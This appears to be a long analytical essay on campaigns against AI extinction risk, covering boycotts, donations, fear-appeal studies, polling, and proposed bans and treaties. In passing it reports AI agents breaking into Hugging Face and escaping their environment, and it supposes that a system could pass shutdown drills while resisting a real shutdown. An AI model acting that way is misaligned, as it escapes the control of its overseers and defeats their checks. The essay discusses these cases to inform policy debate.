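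The direct financial effect of such a campaign is probably small. If a million people each cancelled a $20 monthly subscription for a year, OpenAI would lose $240 million, or about 1% of its revenue if it takes in $25 billion a year. People who use the free version pay nothing, so losing them may save the company money in the short run. Embarrassment may have had more effect, since OpenAI tightened the wording on domestic surveillance in its Pentagon contract within days. But some of its own employees had also criticised the deal, so the boycott can't be given sole credit for the change.

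For anyone worried about losing control of AI, the larger problem is that boycotters can switch to a competitor. Many people who left ChatGPT moved to Anthropic's Claude, which briefly topped Apple's download chart. That may have rewarded a company whose position on military use they preferred, but Anthropic is also racing to build more capable systems. A boycott of one company can push it to behave more like its rivals, but it can't slow the whole industry unless people give up chatbots altogether, which those who rely on them at work are unlikely to do.

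### Giving money

Donations let people pay for someone else's time. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Vael Gates (2026) argues that public campaigning may be the most underfunded part of the effort to make AI safe, given its urgency. Gates thinks the opportunity to slow AI will soon pass, and that groups short of money become too cautious to try anything ambitious. Money is short both for ordinary charities and for the kind of American nonprofit that can lobby without tight limits.

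Gates used to run such a group, and so knows the field well but is also sympathetic to it. Most of the organisations described in the post wrote their own summaries, which nobody checked independently. A donor therefore has to do some research to find out whether a group achieves anything.

If employing one person to do this work costs $100,000 a year (a guess that may be far off), ControlAI's Canadian campaign spent about $740 for each lawmaker it briefed and about $2,500 for each public supporter. That seems cheap next to the tens of millions that the industry's groups have to spend, but it would be expensive if the supporters never did more than sign. A donor could judge the campaign's value by finding out how many supporters have since proposed an amendment, asked a minister a question or voted against their party on AI.

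### Changing career

Wiblin calls switching to full-time work on AI risk "fantastic" for those who can manage it, and 80,000 Hours has spent years helping people do so. It recommends nine AI-focused paths, from technical research and computer security to advocacy and deciding who gets grants. It also suggests journalism, electoral politics and "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Someone who changes career can contribute about two thousand hours a year, whereas MicroCommit asks for about four hours a year.

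People who chose these careers because they feared where AI was going have produced much of the evidence about deceptive or disobedient AI. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic in 2022 to study how AI can evade human control and founded Palisade Research. He later decided that there was plenty of research and that the field needed people who could explain it, which led to his appearance in *The AI Doc*, where he talks about coffee machines. Samuel similarly moved from research to advocacy in Canada.

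But successes like these come from people whose moves worked out. A person's impact is the difference between what she achieves and what would have happened if she had stayed where she was. If a hundred qualified people apply for a research post, the one who gets it adds only what she does beyond what the runner-up would have done. In an area with few applicants, she might add nearly everything she does. Career advice can therefore go out of date as people follow it and the number of applicants grows.

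Some careers may also make the problem worse. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the movement behind much of this advice has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should lead instead. Kokotajlo has a similar worry about cosiness. A safety researcher at an AI company can make its products less dangerous, but she also makes them easier to sell, and she may find it harder to call for a halt once she owns shares. Critics outside the companies avoid that conflict but lose access to the models and to the people who make decisions about them.

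### Fatalism and the attack on Sam Altman's home

All of this advice assumes that alarmed people will look for something useful to do. Critics of the warnings think many will give up instead. Someone who believes that everyone will die whatever she does has no reason to write to Congress. If enough people give up, companies face less pressure and the prediction becomes more likely to come true.

Campaigners know about the problem, and most pair their warnings with reassurance. PauseAI tells visitors, "Your actions matter more than you think." ControlAI says people can prevent extinction if they act now. Craven turned her own fright into tasks within two days, though she was already an activist with a list to add them to.

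Fatalism also rests partly on a mistake about when action is worthwhile. The case for acting depends on how much an action changes the risk, so it can be just as strong when the risk is high. Lowering the chance of catastrophe from 90% to 89% saves as many lives on average as lowering it from 10% to 9%. A person who thinks doom is nearly certain may still be right to despair, but only if she also thinks nobody can change the odds.

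Despair can also turn into violence. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that industry figures, including OpenAI's global affairs head Chris Lehane, blamed the "incendiary rhetoric" of "doomers". A Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

PauseAI condemned the attack and said that it rejects violence. Campaigners also argue that violence can't achieve what they want, because any company or country could build a dangerous system. Hurting one executive, they say, wouldn't stop the race and would make its critics look like extremists. Yudkowsky's notorious remark about airstrikes on a rogue data centre was about governments enforcing an international agreement, and he was not endorsing violence by individuals.

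Lehane had an interest in discrediting people who want to restrain his company, and a post about a book doesn't prove that the book caused a crime. Even if it did, the book's argument could still be true, since an accurate warning can also reach an unstable reader. But the worry has some basis. If a writer tells a large audience that a few named people are about to kill everyone, a very small number of readers may conclude that anything is justified, and they are more likely to do so if the warning offers no other way to help. Unlike Coxon's post, the lists from Wiblin and PauseAI give frightened people lawful things to try, though many of them have only a tiny chance of working.

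## Do the warnings move people to act?

People usually write to Congress about AI only if the issue matters more to them than the other things they could write about. They also need what psychologists call efficacy, the belief that they can do something and that it would make a difference. A popular account can convince people that AI is dangerous without making it a priority for them or giving them that belief.

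The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, while only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, so about 2% expected extinction and included it. That is roughly one in thirteen of those who expected extinction, compared with about one in eighteen of everyone else. Rounding could explain a gap that small, so expecting extinction seems to have had little effect on how voters ranked the issue.

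The title's "don't care" goes too far. A voter who names health care and the cost of living may put AI third, or may leave it out because she can't imagine what a politician would do about it. Jain thinks opinion could move quickly once people see the harm in their own lives, as it did with abortion. Ending *Roe v. Wade* was already unpopular, he says, but polls didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. The poll was taken before the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's post, so AI may rank higher now.

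### Fear with and without a remedy

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* to explain why frightening messages change behaviour in some studies and fail in others. In this model, people who hear a warning first judge how serious the threat is and how likely it is to reach them. If it seems trivial, they stop there. If it frightens them, they consider whether the recommended action works and whether they could carry it out. People who believe both try to control the danger, while the rest try to control their fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or deciding that somebody is manipulating them.

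In a skin cancer example from *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995), a woman who trusts sunscreen puts some on before she goes to the beach, while one who thinks it is too late for her tries not to think about cancer. Witte's model also predicts that if a warning becomes more frightening while the remedy stays the same, people do more and more about the danger until it seems too big for the remedy, and then they give up.

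A remedy doesn't help if people don't feel threatened. In 1988, American officials said that about 80 million households should test for radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer. The tests were cheap and simple, but the public hardly responded because people thought their own risk was low. After the Chernobyl disaster, by contrast, European governments tried to reassure people who were already worried. In a poll of people living near two French nuclear power stations, 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident and 40% wanted to know how the public would be protected if one happened. Forlini's friend, who asked what to do after hearing about Coxon's post, wanted the same kind of information.

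Experiments support Witte's practical advice better than her whole theory. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 research articles covering more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages shifted people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so the typical person who received one scored higher than about 61% of those who didn't. The messages worked better when they included advice on how to avoid the threat, but they usually worked without it too. Witte's model predicts that they backfire when people see no way out. Dolores Albarracín, who helped lead the research, said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that there were "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire".

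Researchers still disagree about how well fear works, but they generally agree that people benefit from being told how to face a threat, according to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*. Less is known about what people do after a warning. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study checked whether people got vaccinated, and it found no difference in tetanus vaccinations between those who saw frightening material and those who didn't.

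Advanced AI also differs from the health risks in most of these experiments because nobody can protect themselves from it alone. Sunscreen protects the person wearing it whatever other people do. A letter to Congress helps only if it changes the law and the law makes AI safer, so the writer has to believe in both steps as well as in her ability to write the letter. She may be right to doubt the first step, because one letter has little chance of changing a vote in Congress. Witte's model also needs some adjustment here, because Witte describes angry protests by people who live near a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear, while PauseAI sees protest as a way of controlling the danger.

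### Jobs, children and extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach and Scala, both of the Seismic Foundation, and their colleagues tried to find out which warnings about AI would get people to sign a petition or contact a representative. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four of the messages at random and asked which were the most and least compelling.

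This method is called best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. The simplest way to score it is to take the number of times people chose a message as best, subtract the number of times they chose it as worst, and divide by the number of times they saw it. Suppose ten people each see the same four messages:

| Message about | Chosen as best | Chosen as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 5 | 2 | +0.3 |
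| Children | 3 | 1 | +0.2 |
| Inequality | 1 | 3 | −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 4 | −0.3 |

If a survey asked people to rate each message out of ten, many would give them all similarly high scores. Best-worst scaling instead makes people pick the best and worst messages from a set.

In the real survey, the jobs theme scored highest on average. The children theme also did very well, and its three messages got the most consistent scores. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth out of six. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that existential risk did poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives, but they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these explanations hold for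 AI.

The scores in the table must add up to zero when everyone sees every message, so if one message scores above zero, another must score below it. If a disaster made all ten people twice as worried about everything on the list, the scores might not change. The survey can therefore show that people find other warnings more compelling than one about extinction, but not that the extinction warning fails to move them. It also can't show that anyone who chose the jobs message would sign a petition about jobs.

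An average can also obscure the people who matter most to a campaign. In the table, one person in ten chose extinction as the best message, and five in ten chose jobs. If those who chose extinction would spend their weekends working for the cause and those who chose jobs would do nothing, a campaign might reasonably prefer the extinction message, even though it came last.

With only three messages per theme, one badly written sentence can affect the result. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero. However, Trippenbach and colleagues found that the theme mattered more than the style of the message, so clumsy writing alone is less likely to explain why extinction came last.

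They also have a stake in the answer, since they want to mobilise the public to demand regulation. They plan to start with harms people already care about and use the resulting pressure to win rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that such a campaign could stall at shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots. But they take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings about it to do badly.

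Jobs may be a weaker theme than the ranking suggests. People in Seismic's focus groups cared a great deal about work but rarely linked politics to their own risk of losing it. They often thought it was up to them to retrain, which in Witte's terms is a private remedy. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes a survey experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, who showed people forecasts that transformative AI would arrive as early as 2026 or as late as 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more worried but didn't significantly change their views about government safety nets. Menon and Zhang varied the date of the threat, not whether there was one, so a different warning about jobs might do more.

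### When there is an incident to point to

Seismic's survey took place before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, when anyone warning of a takeover had to rely on experts, experiments and fiction. Engagious, an American research firm, happened to run focus groups before and after news of the break-in. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. The sessions took place on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20, 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

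Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) explains that the July script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August, after the full extent of the Hugging Face attack had come out, the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the attack. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious concluded that the example had a "sizable persuasive effect" because catastrophe no longer sounded like a guess.

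The change is plausible, but the focus groups can't show how much of it the incident caused. Engagious published neither the number of participants nor their dial scores, and it also rewrote other parts of the script. In the August version, it acknowledged that the risk sounded like science fiction, which may have made people less likely to raise that objection. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users hadn't believed about themselves, with the more successful claim that AI is dehumanising. To isolate the incident's effect, researchers would need to give similar people the same script with and without the incident.

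The recommended script begins with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then covers the Hugging Face attack, and only then turns to future catastrophes. It ends with specific government measures. This order is compatible with Seismic's ranking, since it uses the popular themes to prepare people for the unpopular one. The final step gives listeners a remedy, though some of them doubted it would work. Several liberals worried that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men thought that China would carry on even if the United States regulated itself. These doubts were about the response rather than the danger, so a more frightening account of the danger would not have answered them.

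In the July groups, people supported the proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to convince everyone that AI could kill them. The incident might still matter, because people who already agree with a rule may need a reason to prioritize it.

Making a remote danger feel personal doesn't reliably change what people want done about it. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues had people write stories about their own lives with an AI system that suggested how a distant problem might affect them. One experiment covered cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and another covered cyberattacks on satellites (894 people). Compared with a story by an expert, writing a personal one made both problems feel closer by similar amounts, 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Support for action rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites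 but only 0.16 for science funding. Neither experiment was about AI risk, but people may respond to the Hugging Face story in the same way, agreeing that the danger is real but differing about whether it changes their politics.

### Frightening and hopeful articles

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes an experiment from her master's dissertation at Oxford. (X-risk is short for existential risk.) She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about AI, or to a control group. All three explained that future systems might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One focused on the dangers, one on promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope.

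The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers rated existential risk extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, and the share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. It also produced the strongest support for a six-month pause in some AI development. But readers found it less credible than the other articles, which reduced its effect.

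All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful one, though the differences between the articles were small enough to be due to chance. Johanna found that the hopeful article's apparent advantage came partly from readers' belief that regulation would work, not from hope itself. Frightened people were more likely to support regulation. This fits Witte's model fairly well. Fear helps, but people also want to believe the remedy will work, and an article entirely about danger gives them little reason to think so.

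Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were also slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information about AI and talk to others about it. Johanna didn't check whether they did. She used only one article for each tone, so some readers may have been responding to a particular example or argument rather than to fear or hope. She didn't randomly assign people to believe that regulation works, so her explanation for the hopeful article's effect is less certain than the effect itself. She warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing her statistical methods.

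An article that raises survey support for a pause might be the wrong one to give potential campaign volunteers. Expressing support in a survey takes little effort, but a volunteer has to keep going after her initial fear fades, so the belief that rules can work may matter more for her. No one has yet tested this for AI.

### After a book talk

In March 2026, Nate Soares presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard. He spoke for about 13 minutes, answered questions and objections from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the answers of 89 people who completed both surveys, out of about 180 who attended.

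Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before and after the talk, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. The mean rose by only about 6 percentage points, to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the talk's effect. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next.

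Newcomers changed their estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it. The experts may have already heard Soares's best arguments, or been better at spotting weak ones, but ten people are too few to tell.

Most of the audience already shared Soares's concern. Before he spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did. The share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. The survey had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. Soares also had an interest in the result, as both the speaker and a co-author of the study. The increase was measured within the hour, so it can't show what people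 believed a month later.

Readers can pledge on the book's website to march in Washington, and signing that pledge would be a better measure of commitment. Kestin and Soares didn't report how many people in the room signed it. That number could have been small even if every estimate had risen.

### Does it matter if AI sounds human?

Popular accounts often describe AI systems as thinking, wanting and deceiving. Critics argue that this language makes the systems seem more capable, and perhaps more menacing, than they are. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language changes readers' opinions. Between January and May 2026, they gave Americans several pages of neutral articles about either chatbots or recommendation systems. Some read that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they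 do", and others that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

The wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues looked at 13 outcomes, including whether people blamed the AI for harm, feared losing control of it or expected it to replace doctors. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. This is somewhat reassuring for writers who say that an AI "wants" something, but the experiment tested only a single reading, whereas people meet this kind of language every day for years.

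A separate group, 97 of the 815 people in the final sample, read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. They became much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe. The results were inconclusive on whether they became more afraid of losing control of AI, though that is the central fear in many such warnings. The articles may have made AI seem bad in general without making a takeover more believable.

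The loss of confidence in testing could be a problem for campaigners, because safety testing is one of the main remedies they propose, and in Witte's model people who lose faith in the remedy are more likely to turn away from the warning. It could also be sensible, if the tests are inadequate. A writer who wants readers to demand better testing has to explain both why present tests fall short and why better ones would help. This part of the experiment compared people only with their own earlier answers, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison of wording.

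Hou and colleagues, Johanna, and Kestin and Soares all found that a single text or talk can change what people say about AI, but none of them measured what people did next. Campaign groups could test this fairly cheaply. ControlAI, for example, could randomly send half its new subscribers a frightening email and the other half an email about a remedy, with the same link at the bottom of both. It could then count how many people in each group wrote to their representatives, and how many wrote again three months later.

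### The charge of distraction

Some critics think the warnings do move people, but distract them from the harms AI is already causing. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) appeared in The Intercept six days after Coxon's post, when Altman, Amodei and Musk had just called for slower development. Lennard argued that warning about extinction gives executives "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with those existing harms. She found the timing of their calls suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

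She says it would be a waste of time to speculate about whether the executives believe what they say, because the talk is useful to them either way. That makes her argument harder to answer than the claim that talk of doom is a marketing stunt. But it contains two claims about attention, either of which could be true without the other. One is that a person who hears about extinction worries less about bias or lost jobs. The other is that newspapers, legislatures and donors spend less time and money on those problems.

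Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions, which covered either existential risk, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI might do.

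The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. But they didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing those harms, by 0.18 points. In every group, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

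One result in the second experiment pointed the other way. Headlines about extinction lowered people's ratings of how serious the impact of immediate harms would be by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests, three or four will look significant by chance on average even if none of the hypotheses is true. After they corrected for this, the result fell just short of statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, the ratings rose slightly, which could also be chance. The drop was probably a fluke, though a small effect remains possible.

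These experiments are strong evidence that reading about extinction doesn't immediately displace other worries. They are weaker evidence about the effect of months of coverage, because people read only five headlines, which takes a minute or two, and answered straight afterwards. The test also relied on ratings, so people could give extinction and misinformation eight out of ten each, whereas someone with one free evening has to choose which meeting to attend. Hoes says only, in University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

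### Budgets and hearings

Institutions face stricter limits than a person filling in a survey. A foundation that gives a million dollars to research on superintelligence can't give that money to people denied benefits by a faulty algorithm. A legislative committee that spends a morning on extinction can't spend it on anything else. Hoes and Gilardi didn't study foundations or committees, so their results can't show how either divides its resources.

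*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the political version of the claim largely unsupported. Attention to immediate harms hadn't fallen as talk of existential risk grew, and in some cases it had grown too. Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 emphasised existential risk, but the paper argues that an international meeting can be expected to focus on global problems, just as climate summits focus more on global warming than on local air pollution.

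This is reasonable evidence against a collapse in attention, but it can't rule out a smaller loss. Suppose a committee holds 10 hours of hearings on AI one year, all about bias in hiring. The next year, after a famous scientist warns of extinction, it holds 12 hours on bias and 18 on extinction. If the committee would have dropped AI without the warning, the warning increased the time spent on bias. If it would have held 20 hours on bias anyway, the warning reduced that time by eight hours. The recorded hours are the same in both cases, so researchers would need to compare similar committees, or donors, that were more and less exposed to the warnings.

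Wealthy donors have spent heavily on extinction risk, so some money may have moved away from AI's present harms. But many of those donors became interested in AI because they feared extinction, and might otherwise have funded malaria nets rather than work on algorithmic bias. Legislators, however, have to deal with AI in some form, so an hour spent on one AI bill is more likely to come out of the time for another.

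Lennard may still be right that executives find the subject convenient, since discussing superintelligence lets them avoid questions about a town's water supply. But Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that this tactic, if it is one, won't distract residents from their concerns about water. On November 3, less than two months after Coxon's post, Americans voted against data centres in nearly every place where the issue was on the ballot.

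## How far are the warnings from concrete policy?

Unlike the Americans who voted on data centres in November, campaigners who fear a loss of control want rules for AI systems that don't exist yet. Critics reply that these demands are too vague to become law, or that nobody could enforce the resulting laws.

### Thirty-three principles

The broadest set of demands is the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which came out of a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026. The Future of Life Institute published it in March. Its 33 principles fall under five themes: keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentration of power, protecting the human experience, human agency and liberty, and the responsibility and accountability of AI companies. They range from liability for defective products, which is familiar from consumer law, to far more ambitious goals such as sharing the wealth from AI broadly.

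The declaration's website lists 908 people and 313 organisations as signatories. About twenty of the people work for the Future of Life Institute itself, and several organisations appear twice, so the totals slightly exceed the outside support. The range of signatories is still unusual. It includes Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. The list accompanying the Institute's *New Poll* (2026) also includes the economist Daron Acemoğlu, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

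Signatories agree only "with the spirit" of the principles, so signing doesn't commit them to the details. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of America's largest federation of unions, used the same phrase in a supplementary statement. It wants stronger collective bargaining rights and limits on harmful uses of AI at work, and it warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable.

Several principles deal directly with human agency. People should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems", and AI development must not "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". People should also have the "authority and capacity" to understand and override AI systems. City hall had lost that capacity in the example of the school admissions software. The principle does not specify who would have to employ people with the necessary skills, or who would pay them.

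The Project Liberty Institute, one of the signatories, strongly supported the declaration but noted that its provisions on liability and competition "will need elaboration as we translate principles into actionable policy".

### Five questions for three demands

Officials can enforce a rule only if it specifies who must act, which systems it covers, what threshold applies, how to check compliance and what happens after a breach. A speed limit, for example, requires drivers of motor vehicles to go no faster than 30 miles an hour, with cameras to check and a fine for speeding. The table applies these five questions to three of the declaration's demands.

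| | An off-switch | No superintelligence until it is safe | No enfeeblement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Not stated | Not stated | Whoever designs AI systems |
| Which systems | "Powerful" ones | "Superintelligence", undefined | All of them |
| What threshold | Shutdown must be "prompt" | Broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in | None |
| How to check | Independent oversight, if the system is highly autonomous | Independent oversight, with power to prohibit | Not stated |
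| What happens on breach | Liability for inadequate safety controls | Criminal penalties for executives, but only after catastrophic harm | Perhaps liability, if a court calls enfeeblement a defect |

Each demand looks vaguer on its own than it is, because the details of how compliance would be checked and what would follow a breach are mostly in the declaration's other principles. The missing details are mainly who must act, which systems are covered and what exactly is allowed.

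The off-switch is the proposal closest to becoming law. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, a research and polling group, describes three places to put one. Governments can control access to the specialised chips that AI needs, companies can restrict or withdraw a model that customers are using, and somebody can cut the power or the network at a data centre. But a company can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Cutting the power stops the copies in that building, but not copies that rent computers elsewhere, as in Dean Ball's scenario of agents that support themselves.

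A legislator could turn the demand into a rule fairly easily. Suppose any company that uses more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model must be able to stop every copy on its own hardware within five minutes. Inspectors test this four times a year without notice, and a company that fails can't run the model until it passes. People could argue about each number, but the rule answers all five questions. But a drill shows only that the company can stop a system that isn't resisting. A system that could recognise drills might comply with every one and still resist a real shutdown. The rule would therefore help more with ordinary failures than with the takeover that campaigners fear.

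The demand about superintelligence is harder to turn into a rule, because nobody can tell in advance whether a given training run would produce it. "Broad scientific consensus" could also mean very different things. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of AI researchers thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly. If a simple majority like that counted as consensus, the condition for lifting the ban would already have been met. The ban might last for decades if consensus instead required nine in ten researchers to put the chance of extinction below 1%, since the median answer in the same survey was 5%.

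The warning about enfeeblement is the furthest from becoming law. Calculators have weakened many people's mental arithmetic, so a general rule against tools that weaken skills would either forbid useful ones or mean nothing. A narrow rule could work. For example, a school district could refuse to buy an AI tutor unless students who used it did at least as well in unaided exams as students who didn't, and could cancel the contract if results fell. The Turkish trial in which a tutor gave only hints suggests that some products would pass. But such a rule wouldn't help adults who rely on chatbots in their private lives, such as a man who asks one what to text his girlfriend.

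It may be unfair to expect this much detail from a statement of principles. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and the binding treaties that grew out of it came into force only in 1976. But people who expect superintelligence within a few years need the details much sooner than that.

### Is the vagueness deliberate?

The declaration's principle on superintelligence repeats an earlier appeal. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a short statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it "will be done safely and controllably". Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Bannon and Hinton among those behind the statement. The declaration requires consensus only that it "can be", which is a lower bar because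 something that can be done safely may still be done unsafely.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who later joined OpenAI, objected at the time that such statements can't be turned into policy. He also asked how anyone could establish that superintelligence was safe without building it. This is a serious problem for the signatories. If they answer that one officially approved project should build it first, a ban meant to prevent a loss of control would give a few people extraordinary power.

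Other fields gather evidence about safety before building or using something at full scale. Nuclear regulators review calculations and component tests before construction starts, and doctors begin drug trials with small doses. Regulators could similarly require AI developers to show that their methods of control keep working as models become more capable. But this evidence would be weakest for the last step, from a system that people can outwit to one that they can't, so scientists might never agree on whether the methods would still work.

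Mustafa Suleyman's signature near the top of the declaration's list is the best evidence for the charge that the declaration is vague. Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, signed it in 2026. In November 2025 he had announced a Microsoft team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence", which he says would stay under human control. He can support both the declaration and the project without contradicting himself as long as nobody defines "superintelligence" or "safely".

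The same vagueness makes it possible for Bannon and Rice to sign the same document. Some signatories would probably drop out if it included a precise definition, and more would if it included a precise penalty. The coalition can still show politicians that people in both parties are concerned about AI, but a politician who endorses the principles has promised very little about how she will vote.

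### Could anyone check a ban?

Another criticism is that even a perfectly worded ban would fail, because a company or government could train a superintelligence in secret, and rivals who suspected as much would do the same. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, answered in November 2025 with a draft treaty that is much more concrete than the declaration.

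Governments would have to act, led by the United States and China. The treaty limits the number of calculations used in training, so it doesn't have to define superintelligence. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and allow those between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision. To check compliance, countries would track AI chips and put any cluster equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a registered, monitored facility. A country that broke the rules would face pressure that could escalate to sabotage or military force.

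The focus on chips follows from how long it takes to reach 10²⁴ calculations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ a second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so sixteen of them would take about five years. A data centre with 10,000 could do it in three days, but its size and electricity use make it hard to hide. A cheat would therefore need either a lot of time or a lot of chips in one place, unless many small sites could work together undetected.

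The limit is also strict. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twenty times the treaty's ceiling. People could keep using existing models, but companies could no longer train new ones at anything near the present scale. The drafters accept that this would be costly for industry and financial markets, and that governments don't yet have the political will to sign.

Chip counting works less well as researchers find more efficient methods. If the computing needed for a given result halves every year, after five years a permitted run could achieve what once took 32 times as much computing, more than GPT-4 needed. The drafters would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient. That ban would be much harder to check, since researchers can work out a better method on a whiteboard and test it on a few chips.

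Parts of a ban could be verified, despite what critics claim, but the critics have a stronger case on enforcement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has inspectors and wide support, yet North Korea withdrew from it in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Threatening to attack a Chinese data centre might deter cheating, but carrying out the threat could start a war between nuclear powers. Supporters of the ban have to believe that superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify that risk, and the ban's likely opponents mostly don't believe it is.

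ControlAI has tried another way around defining superintelligence. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, the group's founder, Miotti (2026), urges governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". The group's longer plan, *A Narrow Path* (2024), would stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years by forbidding abilities that might lead to it, such as improving other AI systems and breaking out of the environment in which a system is supposed to run. Inspectors could test for these abilities before anyone built a superintelligence.

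But AI has advanced so quickly that the plan's rules, which looked like limits on future systems, would now restrict existing ones. OpenAI's agents broke out of their environment in the summer of 2026, and companies already use AI in their own research. ControlAI might see that as a reason to hurry, but a legislator would have to explain to employers why she was taking away software they already used.

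Bernie Sanders's promised bill would also pause AI development, and the effect of any pause depends on what has to stop. If companies can't release new models but can keep training them, their most capable systems will accumulate out of public view. If they can't train new models, they can still sell existing ones. If they can't build new data centres, progress will slow gradually, and companies that already have many chips will gain an advantage. The bill would also need a condition for ending the pause, and "until it is safe" raises the problem of consensus again.

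### Do stories of doom narrow the choice?

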